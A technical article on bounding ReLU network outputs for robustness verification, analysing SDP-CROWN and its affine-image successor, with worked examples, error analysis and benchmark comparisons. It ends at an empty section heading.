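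With α-CROWN's slopes, the final bound is also exact for one layer on a centred ball. A neuron with a negative coefficient cᵢ needs the upper line, whose slope on a symmetric interval is ½, so gᵢ = mᵢ = cᵢ/2. A neuron with a positive coefficient can use the lower line 0, so gᵢ = mᵢ = 0. If C is the Euclidean length of the negative entries of c, then g·z is at least −ρC/2 and the offset is −ρC/2. These two values add up to −ρC, which is the true minimum of c·ReLU(z) over the ball. In the two-neuron example, the slopes and the offset each contribute 1 to the bound of 2.

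The bound is exact only for the ball, which can include pre-activations that the network cannot produce. Take the three neurons from the section on exactness, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. Over the unit disc, the true maximum of the sum of their activations is 1. Their pre-activations fill a flat disc of radius √1.5 in three dimensions, which SDP-CROWN has to enclose in a ball of the same radius. The slopes of ½ cancel because the weight vectors add up to 0, which leaves the offset of √1.5 · √3/2, or about 1.06, as the bound. This again matches the bound from the full semidefinite relaxation and is well below the 1.5 from interval-based lines, but it is still above the true maximum.

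For a ball centred elsewhere, the theorem still gives a sound offset, but not always the largest one.

### A gain of at most √n

On a centred ball, for the same slopes, the interval-based offset is −ρ(|m₁| + … + |mₙ|), while SDP-CROWN's offset is −ρ times the Euclidean length of m. The sum of absolute values is at least the Euclidean length and at most √n times that length. SDP-CROWN's offset is therefore at least as tight, and its magnitude is smaller by a factor of at most √n.

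The full factor of √n requires all n entries of m to have the same size. This was true in the two-neuron example, where the offset on y fell from √2 to 1. With 100 equally weighted neurons, the offset would fall to a tenth of its original value. The gain shrinks when a few neurons dominate. For ReLU(z₁) + 0.1·ReLU(z₂), the factor is about 1.09. For an upper bound on ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), there is no gain, because the second neuron uses a lower line with offset 0, which leaves only one non-zero entry in m.

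In their introduction and theory section, Chiu and colleagues correctly describe the improvement as at most a factor of √n. In their experimental section, however, they write that the offset is guaranteed to be "at least a factor of √n tighter", which their own theorem contradicts, as the examples above show. The conference version contains the same wording. In their conclusion, they also refer to a gain of up to √n for a "one-neuron network", but they must mean one layer, since √n is 1 for one neuron.

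The factor applies only to the offset. The final bound also includes the contribution of the slopes, which stays the same, so it usually improves by less. In the two-neuron example, it improves from 2.414 to 2.

### Backward substitution with the new offset

In a deep network, SDP-CROWN follows the same backward pass as α-CROWN and changes only the offsets. In their 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues write both methods as a recursion over layers. Let Bₖ(c) be a lower bound on c·x⁽ᵏ⁾, the weighted sum of the activations of layer k. For an input ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, the starting point is exact:

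B₀(c) = c·x̂ − ρ‖c‖.

For layer k, with weights W and biases b, the bound is

Bₖ(c) = the maximum over α and λ of Bₖ₋₁(Wᵀg) + b·g + h(g, λ), where g depends on c and α.

The offset h(g, λ) comes from the ball for layer k. The slopes of the upper lines still depend on each neuron's interval limits, which the same recursion computes.

Evaluating h takes little more computation than finding the length of a vector, and h has simple derivatives, so one gradient step can update α and λ together. Chiu and colleagues use 300 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method.

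Chiu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with three weight matrices and an input disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). On this disc, the network computes −|x₁ − x₂|, whose true minimum is −√2. Bound propagation gives −2, while SDP-CROWN gives exactly −√2. But the comparison favours SDP-CROWN because they take the interval limits from interval arithmetic, which gives [−2, 2] for both neurons in the second layer. CROWN normally computes limits for hidden neurons with backward passes, which give [−√2, √2] here. With these limits, bound propagation also gives −√2.

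### A ball for every layer

The offset formula needs a ball that contains all the pre-activations of the layer. Two facts supply one. A weight matrix W increases the distance between two points by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Applying ReLUs to two points never increases the distance between them. The pre-activations of layer k therefore lie within

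ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ρ

of the pre-activations that the network computes at x̂. A verifier needs to compute the spectral norms only once per network, and can use a tighter estimate of the radius if it has one.

Chiu and colleagues give the centre of the ball as the product W⁽ᵏ⁾…W⁽¹⁾x̂, which leaves out the ReLUs between the layers. Taken literally, this would be unsound. For example, if the first weight is −1, the second is 1, and the input lies within 0.1 of x̂ = 1, then the first pre-activation is always negative, so the second is always 0. The printed formula gives a ball of radius 0.1 around −1, which does not contain 0. The centre must be the pre-activation that the network computes at x̂. The omission looks like a notational slip, and it doesn't affect their worked example, where the first layer's pre-activations at x̂ are positive.

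### Using the ball and the intervals together

The radius ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ is a worst case for the whole layer, while interval limits can be tight for individual neurons. For the same slopes, both offsets are valid, so a verifier can always keep the larger. Chiu and colleagues also derive an offset that uses both kinds of information at once. They add the triangle relaxation's upper line for each unstable neuron to the semidefinite program, which introduces a multiplier τᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron. For a ball and intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ], the offset becomes

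h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖m‖²/λ) + τ₁l₁u₁ + … + τₙlₙuₙ,

where now

mᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − τᵢlᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + τᵢuᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

Setting every τᵢ to 0 recovers the offset for the ball. Letting λ go to 0 and setting τᵢ = |cᵢ|/(uᵢ − lᵢ) for the neurons with negative coefficients recovers the interval-based offset for α-CROWN's slopes. With the best multipliers, the combined offset is therefore at least as good as either.

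Combining the intervals with the ball can also give a smaller offset than either alone. Suppose three activations are summed, their pre-activations lie in a ball of radius 1 around 0, and the interval is [−0.1, 0.1] for the first and [−1, 1] for the other two. With slopes of ½, the offset on the sum is 1.05 from the intervals, 0.866 from the ball, and 0.754 from the combination. The combined offset is smaller because the first neuron can contribute almost nothing and the ball limits the other two jointly. However, the verifier has to tune one multiplier per neuron as well as one per layer.

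Chiu and colleagues state this result for ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Such an ellipsoid has a separate radius for each neuron, so it can fit a layer in which some pre-activations vary much more than others.

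## Errors from the shape of the set and from the choice of slope

A linear bound on a layer of ReLUs can be loose because the verifier builds it over too large a set of pre-activations or chooses a poor linear function for that set. Chiu and colleagues (2026) call the first error geometric loss and the second functional loss. They use the distinction to explain why SDP-CROWN is loose on many ordinary networks and to design a tighter successor.

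Let Z be the set of pre-activations that a layer can produce, and Z̃ the larger set over which the verifier builds its bound. For a lower bound on c·ReLU(z), we can measure the two losses as

- geometric loss: the minimum of c·ReLU(z) over Z, minus its minimum over Z̃
- functional loss: the minimum of c·ReLU(z) over Z̃, minus the best minimum over Z̃ of any linear bound g·z + h that the method can choose.

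α-CROWN takes Z̃ to be a box with one interval per neuron. Within a single layer it has no functional loss. A neuron with a negative weight does most harm at the top of its interval, where the upper line meets the ReLU. An unstable neuron with a positive weight contributes at least 0, and the lower line 0 gives exactly that. All of α-CROWN's error in one layer is therefore geometric.

The final bound can be better than the geometric loss suggests, because the verifier minimises the linear function over the actual input set rather than over the box.

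### Two ReLUs over an off-centre disc

SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss by intersecting the box with a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But it keeps α-CROWN's slopes, which can cause functional loss when the ball is not centred on 0.

Take y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), where (z₁, z₂) lies in a disc of radius 2 around (1, 1). The true maximum of y is 2 + 2√2, about 4.828, at the point where z₁ = z₂ = 1 + √2. Each pre-activation ranges over [−1, 3], so each upper line has slope 0.75 and offset 0.75. Over the box, the sum of the two lines reaches 6, which is also the largest value of y there. Over the disc it reaches only

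0.75(2 + 2√2) + 1.5 ≈ 5.121.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but replaces the total offset of 1.5 with 1.25, the value its formula gives at the best multiplier, λ = 0.25. This lowers the bound to 4.871. Adding the interval constraints to the formula doesn't lower it further. Tuning α doesn't either, because α sets only the lower lines, and an upper bound on y uses only the upper lines.

If both slopes are 0.7 instead, the best multiplier is about 0.212 and the total offset is 1.449. The bound is then 0.7 · 4.828 + 1.449 = 4.828, which is exact. Any shared slope from 0 to 1/√2 (about 0.707) also gives the exact bound, so the slope from the interval is only slightly too steep.

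In this example, the offset formula contributes to the error along with the inherited slope, which Chiu and colleagues name as the central weakness of SDP-CROWN. The smallest valid offset for slopes of 0.75 is 1.207, which would also give the exact bound, but the semidefinite relaxation behind the formula guarantees only 1.25. Flatter slopes help because the relaxation is exact for them.

With the centre of the disc moved to (1, 0), the error comes entirely from the slopes. The intervals are now [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], with slopes 0.75 and 0.5. SDP-CROWN's offset of 1.368 is the smallest valid one for these slopes, but the bound is 3.921, compared with a true maximum of 3.828. The function 0.75z₁ + 0.5z₂ reaches its maximum over the disc at a point other than y, so no offset can make the bound exact with these slopes. A slope of 0.5 for both neurons makes it exact.

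| Upper bound on y | Disc around (1, 1) | Disc around (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval slopes and offsets | 5.121 | 4.303 |
| Interval slopes, SDP-CROWN offset | 4.871 | 3.921 |
| Free slopes, SDP-CROWN offset | 4.828 | 3.828 |
| True maximum | 4.828 | 3.828 |

The 2026 method therefore tunes every slope as a free variable, together with the multipliers. In a single layer, slopes of 0 can be enough, as they are for both discs. In a deeper network, the slopes determine which terms from earlier layers cancel, so the verifier has to balance that cancellation against the size of the offset.

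### Upright enclosures of a tilted set

Both discs above describe the pre-activations exactly. But in practice, a weight matrix W usually maps a ball of inputs to a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN must enclose in an axis-aligned one.

In their 2025 paper, Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that has inputs in the unit disc and pre-activations

z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

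The pre-activations fill a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.618 and 0.618. The formula for the upright enclosure starts from the half-widths of the two intervals, 0.707 and 1.581, and multiplies both by the same factor κ until the ellipse contains the whole set. Here κ is about 1.203, so the half-axes are 0.851 and 1.902. (The figure in the paper gives 0.546 and 1.936, but this can't be right, because z₁ reaches 0.707.)

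The true maximum of ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) is 2, at x = (1, 0). With slopes of ½, the enclosures give these upper bounds.

| Set used for the offset | Area | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1.618 | 8.22 | 2.144 |
| Box | 4.47 | 2.144 |
| Upright ellipse | 5.08 | 2.042 |
| Upright ellipse and box together | 4.26 | 2.027 |
| Tilted ellipse | 3.14 | 2 |

For a layer of m neurons, κ lies between 1 and √m. It equals 1 when the rows of W are perpendicular, which makes the upright ellipsoid exact. When all the rows are parallel, κ equals √m and the ellipsoid contains the entire box, so it does not tighten the interval bounds.

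Chiu and colleagues describe the same problem with the condition number of W, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it stretches a vector. When each axis is rescaled so that the upright ellipsoid becomes a unit ball, the enclosure is wider than the true set by exactly this ratio in the set's narrowest direction. In the example the ratio is 1.618. If two neurons have nearly parallel weights, their pre-activations almost determine each other and the ratio becomes very large. The verifier's linear bound must then hold for many pairs of values that the neurons can't produce together.

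A large condition number doesn't fully explain which networks are hard for SDP-CROWN. Two of the MNIST networks in the 2026 paper have identical layer sizes, and the first layer of each maps 784 pixels to 3,136 neurons. The set of pre-activations therefore has no width in at least 2,352 directions, which makes the condition number infinite for both networks. But the product of the layers' spectral norms is 1.14 for the network trained to keep it small and 1,132 for the ordinary one, so the same relative enlargement loosens the ordinary network's bounds far more.

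### Keeping the affine image

The 2026 method adds the set

{Wx + b : x in an upright ellipsoid around x̂}

to the interval and ellipsoid constraints. Chiu and colleagues call this set an affine image. For the first layer and a ball of inputs, it is exactly the set of reachable pre-activations, so there is no geometric loss.

Chiu and colleagues derive the new offset from the dual of a semidefinite program, but we can also obtain it by extending the penalty argument for SDP-CROWN. The earlier formula penalises all deviations from the centre ẑ with a single multiplier λ. The new one gives each neuron its own multiplier λⱼ > 0. For every vector z,

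c·ReLU(z) − g·z + ½Σ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² ≥ −½Σ (mⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²),

where mⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0), as before. To turn this into a bound on c·ReLU(z), the verifier needs to know how large the total penalty can become on the reachable set.

Write an input as x̂ + Du, where the diagonal matrix D contains the half-axes of the input ellipsoid and u has length at most 1. Then z − ẑ = WDu, and

Σ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² = u·Mu, with M = DWᵀΛWD,

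where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λⱼ. If no eigenvalue of M exceeds σ, the total is at most σ. A valid offset is therefore

h = −½(σ + Σ (mⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)).

In the tilted example, the best multipliers are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/3. M is then diagonal with entries 1 and 1/3, so σ = 1. The formula gives h = −1, and the upper bound is exactly 2.

The condition on σ requires σI − M to be positive semidefinite. M has a row for every input and generally few zeros, and it changes whenever the verifier adjusts a multiplier. Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step, which SDP-CROWN was designed to avoid.

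A simple way to satisfy the condition is to set σ to the largest λⱼ times the squared spectral norm of WD. Chiu and colleagues equate this test with the earlier SDP-CROWN. With this test, raising the smaller multipliers to match the largest leaves σ unchanged and can only tighten the offset, so the best multipliers are all equal. Equal multipliers make the test exact, but the formula then gives the same result for the tilted ellipse as for a disc, and the bound in the example returns to 2.144.

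### The diagonal-dominance test

Chiu and colleagues instead choose a positive number lᵢ for each input and require

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| for every row i,

where the sum runs over all j other than i. The verifier sets σ to the largest of these row sums, or to 0 if they are all negative, and tunes the numbers lᵢ together with the other multipliers.

The test is sound because no eigenvalue of M can exceed the largest row sum. Suppose that Mv = μv for some non-zero vector v. Write each entry as vⱼ = lⱼwⱼ and pick the row i where |wᵢ| is largest. Dividing the equation for that row by lᵢwᵢ gives

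μ = Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)(wⱼ/wᵢ)Mᵢⱼ.

Every ratio wⱼ/wᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so μ is at most the sum in the test. This is a scaled version of Gershgorin's circle theorem. Unlike an iterative eigenvalue method, it gives an upper bound that needs no further check.

A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. According to *Some Applications of Polynomial Optimization in Operations Research and Real-Time Decision Making* (2015), it is scaled diagonally dominant if multiplying its columns by suitable positive numbers makes it diagonally dominant. Here the matrix is σI − M, and those numbers are the lᵢ.

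*DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) uses such matrices to replace semidefinite programs with linear or second-order cone programs. This is safe because every scaled diagonally dominant matrix is positive semidefinite. However, some positive semidefinite matrices are not scaled diagonally dominant, so the test can reject values of σ that are large enough. According to *Optimization over Structured Subsets of Positive Semidefinite Matrices via Column Generation* (2015), moving from positive semidefinite to scaled diagonally dominant and then to plain diagonally dominant matrices makes larger problems tractable but worsens the approximation.

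We can say exactly what the test gives up. *Inner approximating the completely positive cone* (2018) recalls that a matrix is scaled diagonally dominant if and only if it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two of the variables. Consider three neurons that compute the differences x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, with all λⱼ = 1 and inputs in a unit ball. M has 2 in each diagonal entry and −1 everywhere else, and its largest eigenvalue is 3. For σ = 3,

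u·(σI − M)u = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)².

This is never negative, but it is a single square that ties three inputs together, and no sum of two-variable squares equals it. The test needs σ = 4, for which the expression becomes

(u₁ + u₂)² + (u₂ + u₃)² + (u₁ + u₃)².

The test fails to accept 3 because it ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries. With the best lᵢ, it gives the largest eigenvalue of M after those entries are replaced by their absolute values. It is therefore exact whenever they are non-negative. It is also exact for any layer with two inputs, since there is only one off-diagonal entry and, if it is negative, flipping the sign of one input makes it positive.

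In the three-neuron example, the older spectral test gives the exact value, 3, so the new test is not always tighter. The published theorem avoids this problem by also keeping the upright ellipsoid, with its own multiplier η ≥ 0. If the ellipsoid has half-axes dⱼ, the theorem adds η to σ and replaces each λⱼ inside M by λⱼ − η/dⱼ². Choosing λⱼ = η/dⱼ² makes M zero and recovers the earlier SDP-CROWN offset. With the best multipliers, the new offset is therefore never looser than the old one for the same slopes. The theorem also keeps the interval constraints, with a multiplier τⱼ for each neuron.

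The bound for a single layer is jointly concave in the slopes and the multipliers λⱼ, τⱼ and η when the lᵢ are fixed. If the verifier also tunes the lᵢ, joint concavity no longer holds, so gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum.

### Why convolutional layers suit the test

The entry of M for two inputs is non-zero only if some neuron receives both. In a fully connected layer, nearly every pair of inputs meets this condition, and the row sums can be much larger than the true eigenvalue. For 784 inputs, 784 neurons, random weights of ±1 and equal multipliers, the row sums are about six times the true eigenvalue.

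In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small window of the image. With windows of 4 by 4 pixels, a pixel can share a window only with pixels in the 7 by 7 patch around it. For a grey image of 784 pixels, each row of M therefore has at most 49 non-zero entries, so fewer unwanted contributions can accumulate. This also reduces computation. Chiu and colleagues' program for graphics processors processes the windows in parallel and adds up only the non-zero entries, without forming the full matrix.

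Chiu and colleagues support their choice with a plot of WᵀW for one such layer, which shows non-zero entries concentrated near the diagonal. But diagonal dominance depends on the size of the entries, which the plot doesn't show. A sparse matrix can still have row sums far above its largest eigenvalue if many off-diagonal entries are large and of mixed sign.

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) had already used convolutional structure in a similar way. It rescales the columns of a weight matrix P by a closed-form rule that keeps the spectral norm at or below 1. The rule also applies to convolutions, and the bound is tight when the columns are orthogonal, which makes PᵀP diagonal. This method changes the network during training, whereas affine-image SDP-CROWN leaves the trained weights unchanged.

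### Later layers and other input sets

After the first layer, the affine image is only as tight as the set the verifier carries forward. The theorem starts each layer from an upright ellipsoid, so the method captures the tilt from each weight matrix but discards it at the next ReLU. Error from the shape of the set therefore still builds up with depth. Chiu and colleagues leave tighter enclosures that combine several layers to future work. In their experiments on ordinary networks, they used the affine image only for the first layer, which was convolutional in every case.

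The theorem also extends to inputs in a box. The verifier then maximizes the total penalty over a box of vectors u instead of a ball, so it adds the row sums instead of taking the largest. For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over its original box, this gives 2.414, the same bound as the full semidefinite relaxation. The method currently supports only ReLU networks.

### Adding branch-and-bound

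Chiu and colleagues also run the method inside the α,β-CROWN branch-and-bound search, where they replace only the bound for each subproblem. After a split on the sign of zⱼ, the verifier subtracts βzⱼ, with β ≥ 0, from the objective on the half where zⱼ ≥ 0. This can't raise the objective on that half, so any lower bound on the new objective also holds for the old one. On the other half, the verifier adds βzⱼ instead.

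Each subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers, so a few gradient steps are enough. To save more time, Chiu and colleagues fix the multipliers of the affine-image term, including the lᵢ, at the values they found before the first split. The verifier then computes this term, the slowest part of the bound to evaluate, only once.

Fixing these multipliers can loosen the bound. Once a split settles a neuron's sign, its ReLU is linear on that half and no longer needs a penalty, but its λⱼ can still add to σ. So although each bound is faster to compute, the verifier may need more splits.

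## How much accuracy each method gains in tests

When the inputs form a Euclidean ball, bounds derived from semidefinite programs certify far more images than interval-based linear bounds, usually in seconds to about a minute per image. The evidence is weaker when the inputs form a box. Full semidefinite programs clearly beat linear methods in early tests, but the most recent test compared them only with each other, and no entrant in the 2026 verification competition reported using one.

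### Balls: networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They ran α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN for 300 gradient steps each, and three branch-and-bound verifiers for up to 300 seconds per image. Two of these verifiers, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, also add cutting planes (extra linear constraints), and they adapted both so that the cuts accounted for the ball. They used PGD attacks to get an upper limit on verified accuracy.

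The test also included a much simpler verifier based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on this constant. Over a ball of radius ρ, the true class's score minus a wrong one's is therefore at least

c·f(x̂) − ρ·‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖·‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖,

where N is the number of layers. After computing the norms, a verifier needs only an ordinary run of the network for each image.

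The verified accuracies, in per cent, were as follows. The branching column gives the best of GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and β-CROWN.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | Branching | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
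| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

Chiu and colleagues could run a full semidefinite program only on the MLP, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The semidefinite program certified 53% of the images in about 18 minutes each, while a linear program certified 9% in 75 seconds. Both programs used the same limits on the hidden neurons, so the 44-point difference comes from the semidefinite constraints, not from tighter intervals.

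SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image on the MLP, against 1.2 for α-CROWN. It closed 31 points of the 51.5-point accuracy gap between α-CROWN and the full semidefinite program, in less than 1% of the time the full program took. All three branching verifiers did better than SDP-CROWN on this network, although they needed about three to five minutes per image. Chiu and colleagues conclude that SDP-CROWN "consistently outperforms" the best existing verifiers, but this network is an exception in their table.

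On the other eight networks, SDP-CROWN certified the most images. The largest, the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, has four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 2.5 million weights. On this network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 47. The branching verifiers used almost their full 300 seconds and certified at most 6% of the images.

### How much the Lipschitz training helped

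α-CROWN is a weak baseline for these networks. SDP-CROWN's lead over it ranges from 18 to 81.5 points, but its lead over the Lipschitz product is only 2.5 to 16.5 points. On the large MNIST network, the product of the norms certified 77% after one second of computation for the whole network, while SDP-CROWN spent 88 seconds on each image to reach 79.5%.

The Lipschitz product does so well because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to keep it small. They first trained an ordinary network, then trained a new one from scratch to match its outputs while penalizing large spectral norms. They aimed for a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the resulting products range from 0.79 to 5.13. SDP-CROWN uses the same norms to compute the ball for each layer, so the retraining helps it too.

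Retraining with a penalty lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The MNIST ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of them correctly, compared with 98.5% for a network with the same layers trained without the penalty. For CNN-A, the figures are 62% and 80.5%.

Chiu and colleagues also used LipSDP, a semidefinite programming method, to find a tighter Lipschitz constant. This raised verified accuracy by at most 2 points over the simple product and took up to 1.9 hours per network. A Lipschitz constant must hold for all inputs and directions, so even a tight one, unlike SDP-CROWN, does not account for which neurons are active near a given image.

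Chiu and colleagues also measured how the bounds changed as the radius grew. For three of the networks, they averaged the lower bounds on c·f(x) over ten images and nine wrong classes per image. α-CROWN's bound fell steeply on the large network, and on the MLP the linear program's bound was only slightly better than α-CROWN's. α-CROWN's average offset also dropped quickly with the radius on the two convolutional networks, while SDP-CROWN's changed much less. This supports the explanation that α-CROWN loses most of its accuracy in the offsets.

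### Balls: networks without Lipschitz training

Chiu and colleagues (2026) also tested five networks from earlier studies by Salman and colleagues and by Dathathri and colleagues. The networks' developers had trained them normally (NOR) or against attacks (ADV and Adv), without penalizing the spectral norms. The products of these norms range from 325 to 1,132. For CNN-A-Adv the product is 632, which limits the movement of the output vector only to 79 at radius 32/255. The Lipschitz baseline certified no images on any of the five networks.

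The branching verifiers had 150 seconds per image. Verified accuracies are again in per cent.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
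| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The original SDP-CROWN does much worse here than on the retrained networks. On CNN-A-Adv it certified 9% of the images, fewer than BICCOS. Attacks show that at most 63.5% can be certified. The affine-image version certified 39.5%, and branching raised this to 49%. The 2025 results therefore overstate what the original method achieves on networks that were not retrained for it.

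The extra accuracy takes more time on most of these networks. On CNN-A-Adv, the average time per image was 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN, 8 for SDP-CROWN, 25 for the affine-image method and 49 for the version with branching. BICCOS averaged 123 seconds because it reached the time limit on most images. A longer limit might not help much, because on the retrained MNIST ConvSmall, BICCOS certified 17% both with a 300-second limit in 2025 and with a 150-second limit in 2026, though on different hardware.

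Branching still leaves many images undecided. On the normally trained MNIST network, the best verified accuracy is 11.5 percentage points below the upper limit set by attacks, and on the CIFAR-10 networks it is 11 to 14.5 points below. Chiu and colleagues call the result on the normally trained MNIST network close to saturation, but that description fits the adversarially trained MNIST network much better, where the difference is 2 points.

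The adversarially trained MNIST network has the same layers as the retrained ConvSmall but did not use Lipschitz training. With branching, the affine-image method certified 96.5% of images on the adversarially trained network at radius 0.25, and 84.5% on the retrained ConvSmall at the slightly larger radius of 0.3. The adversarially trained network is also 11 points more accurate on unmodified images. With a tighter verifier, developers may no longer need to give up so much ordinary accuracy to make a network verifiable, at least for this architecture.

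### Which change produced the gain

Chiu and colleagues used an ablation to see what each of their 2026 changes contributed. They first ran the original SDP-CROWN with free slopes, then added the affine image with all scaling numbers in the diagonal-dominance test fixed at 1, and finally tuned those numbers.

On the networks without Lipschitz training, each step tightened the average bound over 20 images and nine wrong classes, so all parts of the method contribute. The differences grew with the radius. The ablation measures average bounds, so we can't tell from it how many of the 30.5 points gained on CNN-A-Adv come from each part.

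On the retrained networks, the three variants gave almost the same bounds, so the improvement there must come mainly from the free slopes. Verified accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points on the eight convolutional networks and by 11.5 points on the MLP, from 32.5% to 44%. Branching raised the MLP's verified accuracy to 49.5%, at an average of 8.4 seconds per image. This is close to the 53% of the full semidefinite program, which took about 18 minutes.

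### How far to trust the ball results

Both tables come from the developers of SDP-CROWN. Some of them also helped develop α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and the full semidefinite solver, so they are unlikely to have set up those baselines badly. But they chose the networks and radii, and an independent test could use ones less favourable to SDP-CROWN.

The 2026 comparison omits GCP-CROWN on the grounds that it cannot generate proper cuts for a ball. However, the 2025 paper had adapted GCP-CROWN for this purpose, and it reached 41% on the MLP, the best result of any branching verifier. The affine-image method reached 44%, so the omission does not change the ranking on that network.

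Sampling error affects the absolute figures more than the ranking. With 200 images, a verified accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points as an estimate for the whole test set. The 2026 paper doesn't state its sample size, but all its percentages are multiples of 0.5, which fits 200 images. The ranking is less affected because all verifiers ran on the same images, and most of the differences on the five harder networks are far too large to be due to chance.

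The evidence on full semidefinite programs is much weaker because it comes from one network with 200 hidden neurons. The 53% result shows that the relaxation can be nearly exact on a small retrained network, but its tightness on the convolutional networks wasn't measured because the solver would have taken too long.

### Boxes: the early semidefinite tests

Most tests of full semidefinite programs use a box as the input region. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three MNIST networks at radius 0.1. On a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained against attacks, they certified 82% of test images. A linear programming method certified none, and attacks showed that at most 91% could be certified. On another network, trained with the linear relaxation in its loss, the semidefinite program certified 80% and the linear method 78%.

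The gain therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained, as it did when Salman and colleagues solved the full triangle LP.

In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues extended the comparison to convolutional networks that had not been trained for verification. Their first-order solver raised verified accuracy from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The main baselines in both studies were linear relaxations, so the gains are over linear bounds, not interval arithmetic. Both studies also predate linear verifiers that combine tuned slopes, cutting planes and fast branch-and-bound, which could narrow the gap.

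### Boxes: semidefinite programs compared with each other

Boyer and colleagues ran a more recent test, but it included only semidefinite verifiers. They used three fully connected networks trained to resist attacks and the first ten images of each class, 100 from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-100. The MNIST images came from the training set, on which a network may do better than on new images. The table shows how many images each program certified.

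| Network | Radius | Correctly classified | One program for all classes | Layered, with RLT cuts | Layered, without RLT cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100 | 0.026 | 96 of 100 | 25 | 41 | 41 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 0.015 | 100 of 100 | 71 | 56 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 139 of 1,000 | 121 | – | – |

The unsplit program from 2018 certified nothing within a reasonable time on any of the three networks.

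In tests by Boyer and colleagues, adding RLT cuts (products of linear constraints) to the layered program did not increase the number of images certified on either MNIST network, although they write that the cuts improve the certification rate. The cuts also made the program about 7 times slower on one network and 13 times slower on the other. They may have tightened some bounds without pushing any past zero, which would not help a user who only needs to know which images are robust.

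The single program for all classes certified 15 more images than the layered programs on the larger MNIST network and 16 fewer on the smaller one. Boyer and colleagues attribute part of the loss to removing active neurons. On CIFAR-100, the single program certified 87% of the correctly classified images, but the network classified so few correctly that verified accuracy was only 12.1%. The radius was also very small, about a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The layered programs ran on only one CIFAR-100 image, so we can't compare the two methods' accuracy on that dataset.

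The table has no columns for an attack or a linear verifier, which limits what these results show about semidefinite programs in general. Without an attack, we can't tell how many of the 55 or more uncertified images on the 9×100 network are vulnerable. We also need a linear verifier's results to tell how many more images were certified because of the semidefinite constraints. Boyer and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to compute the bounds on hidden neurons, but they did not report how many images it could certify by itself.

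### The 2026 competition

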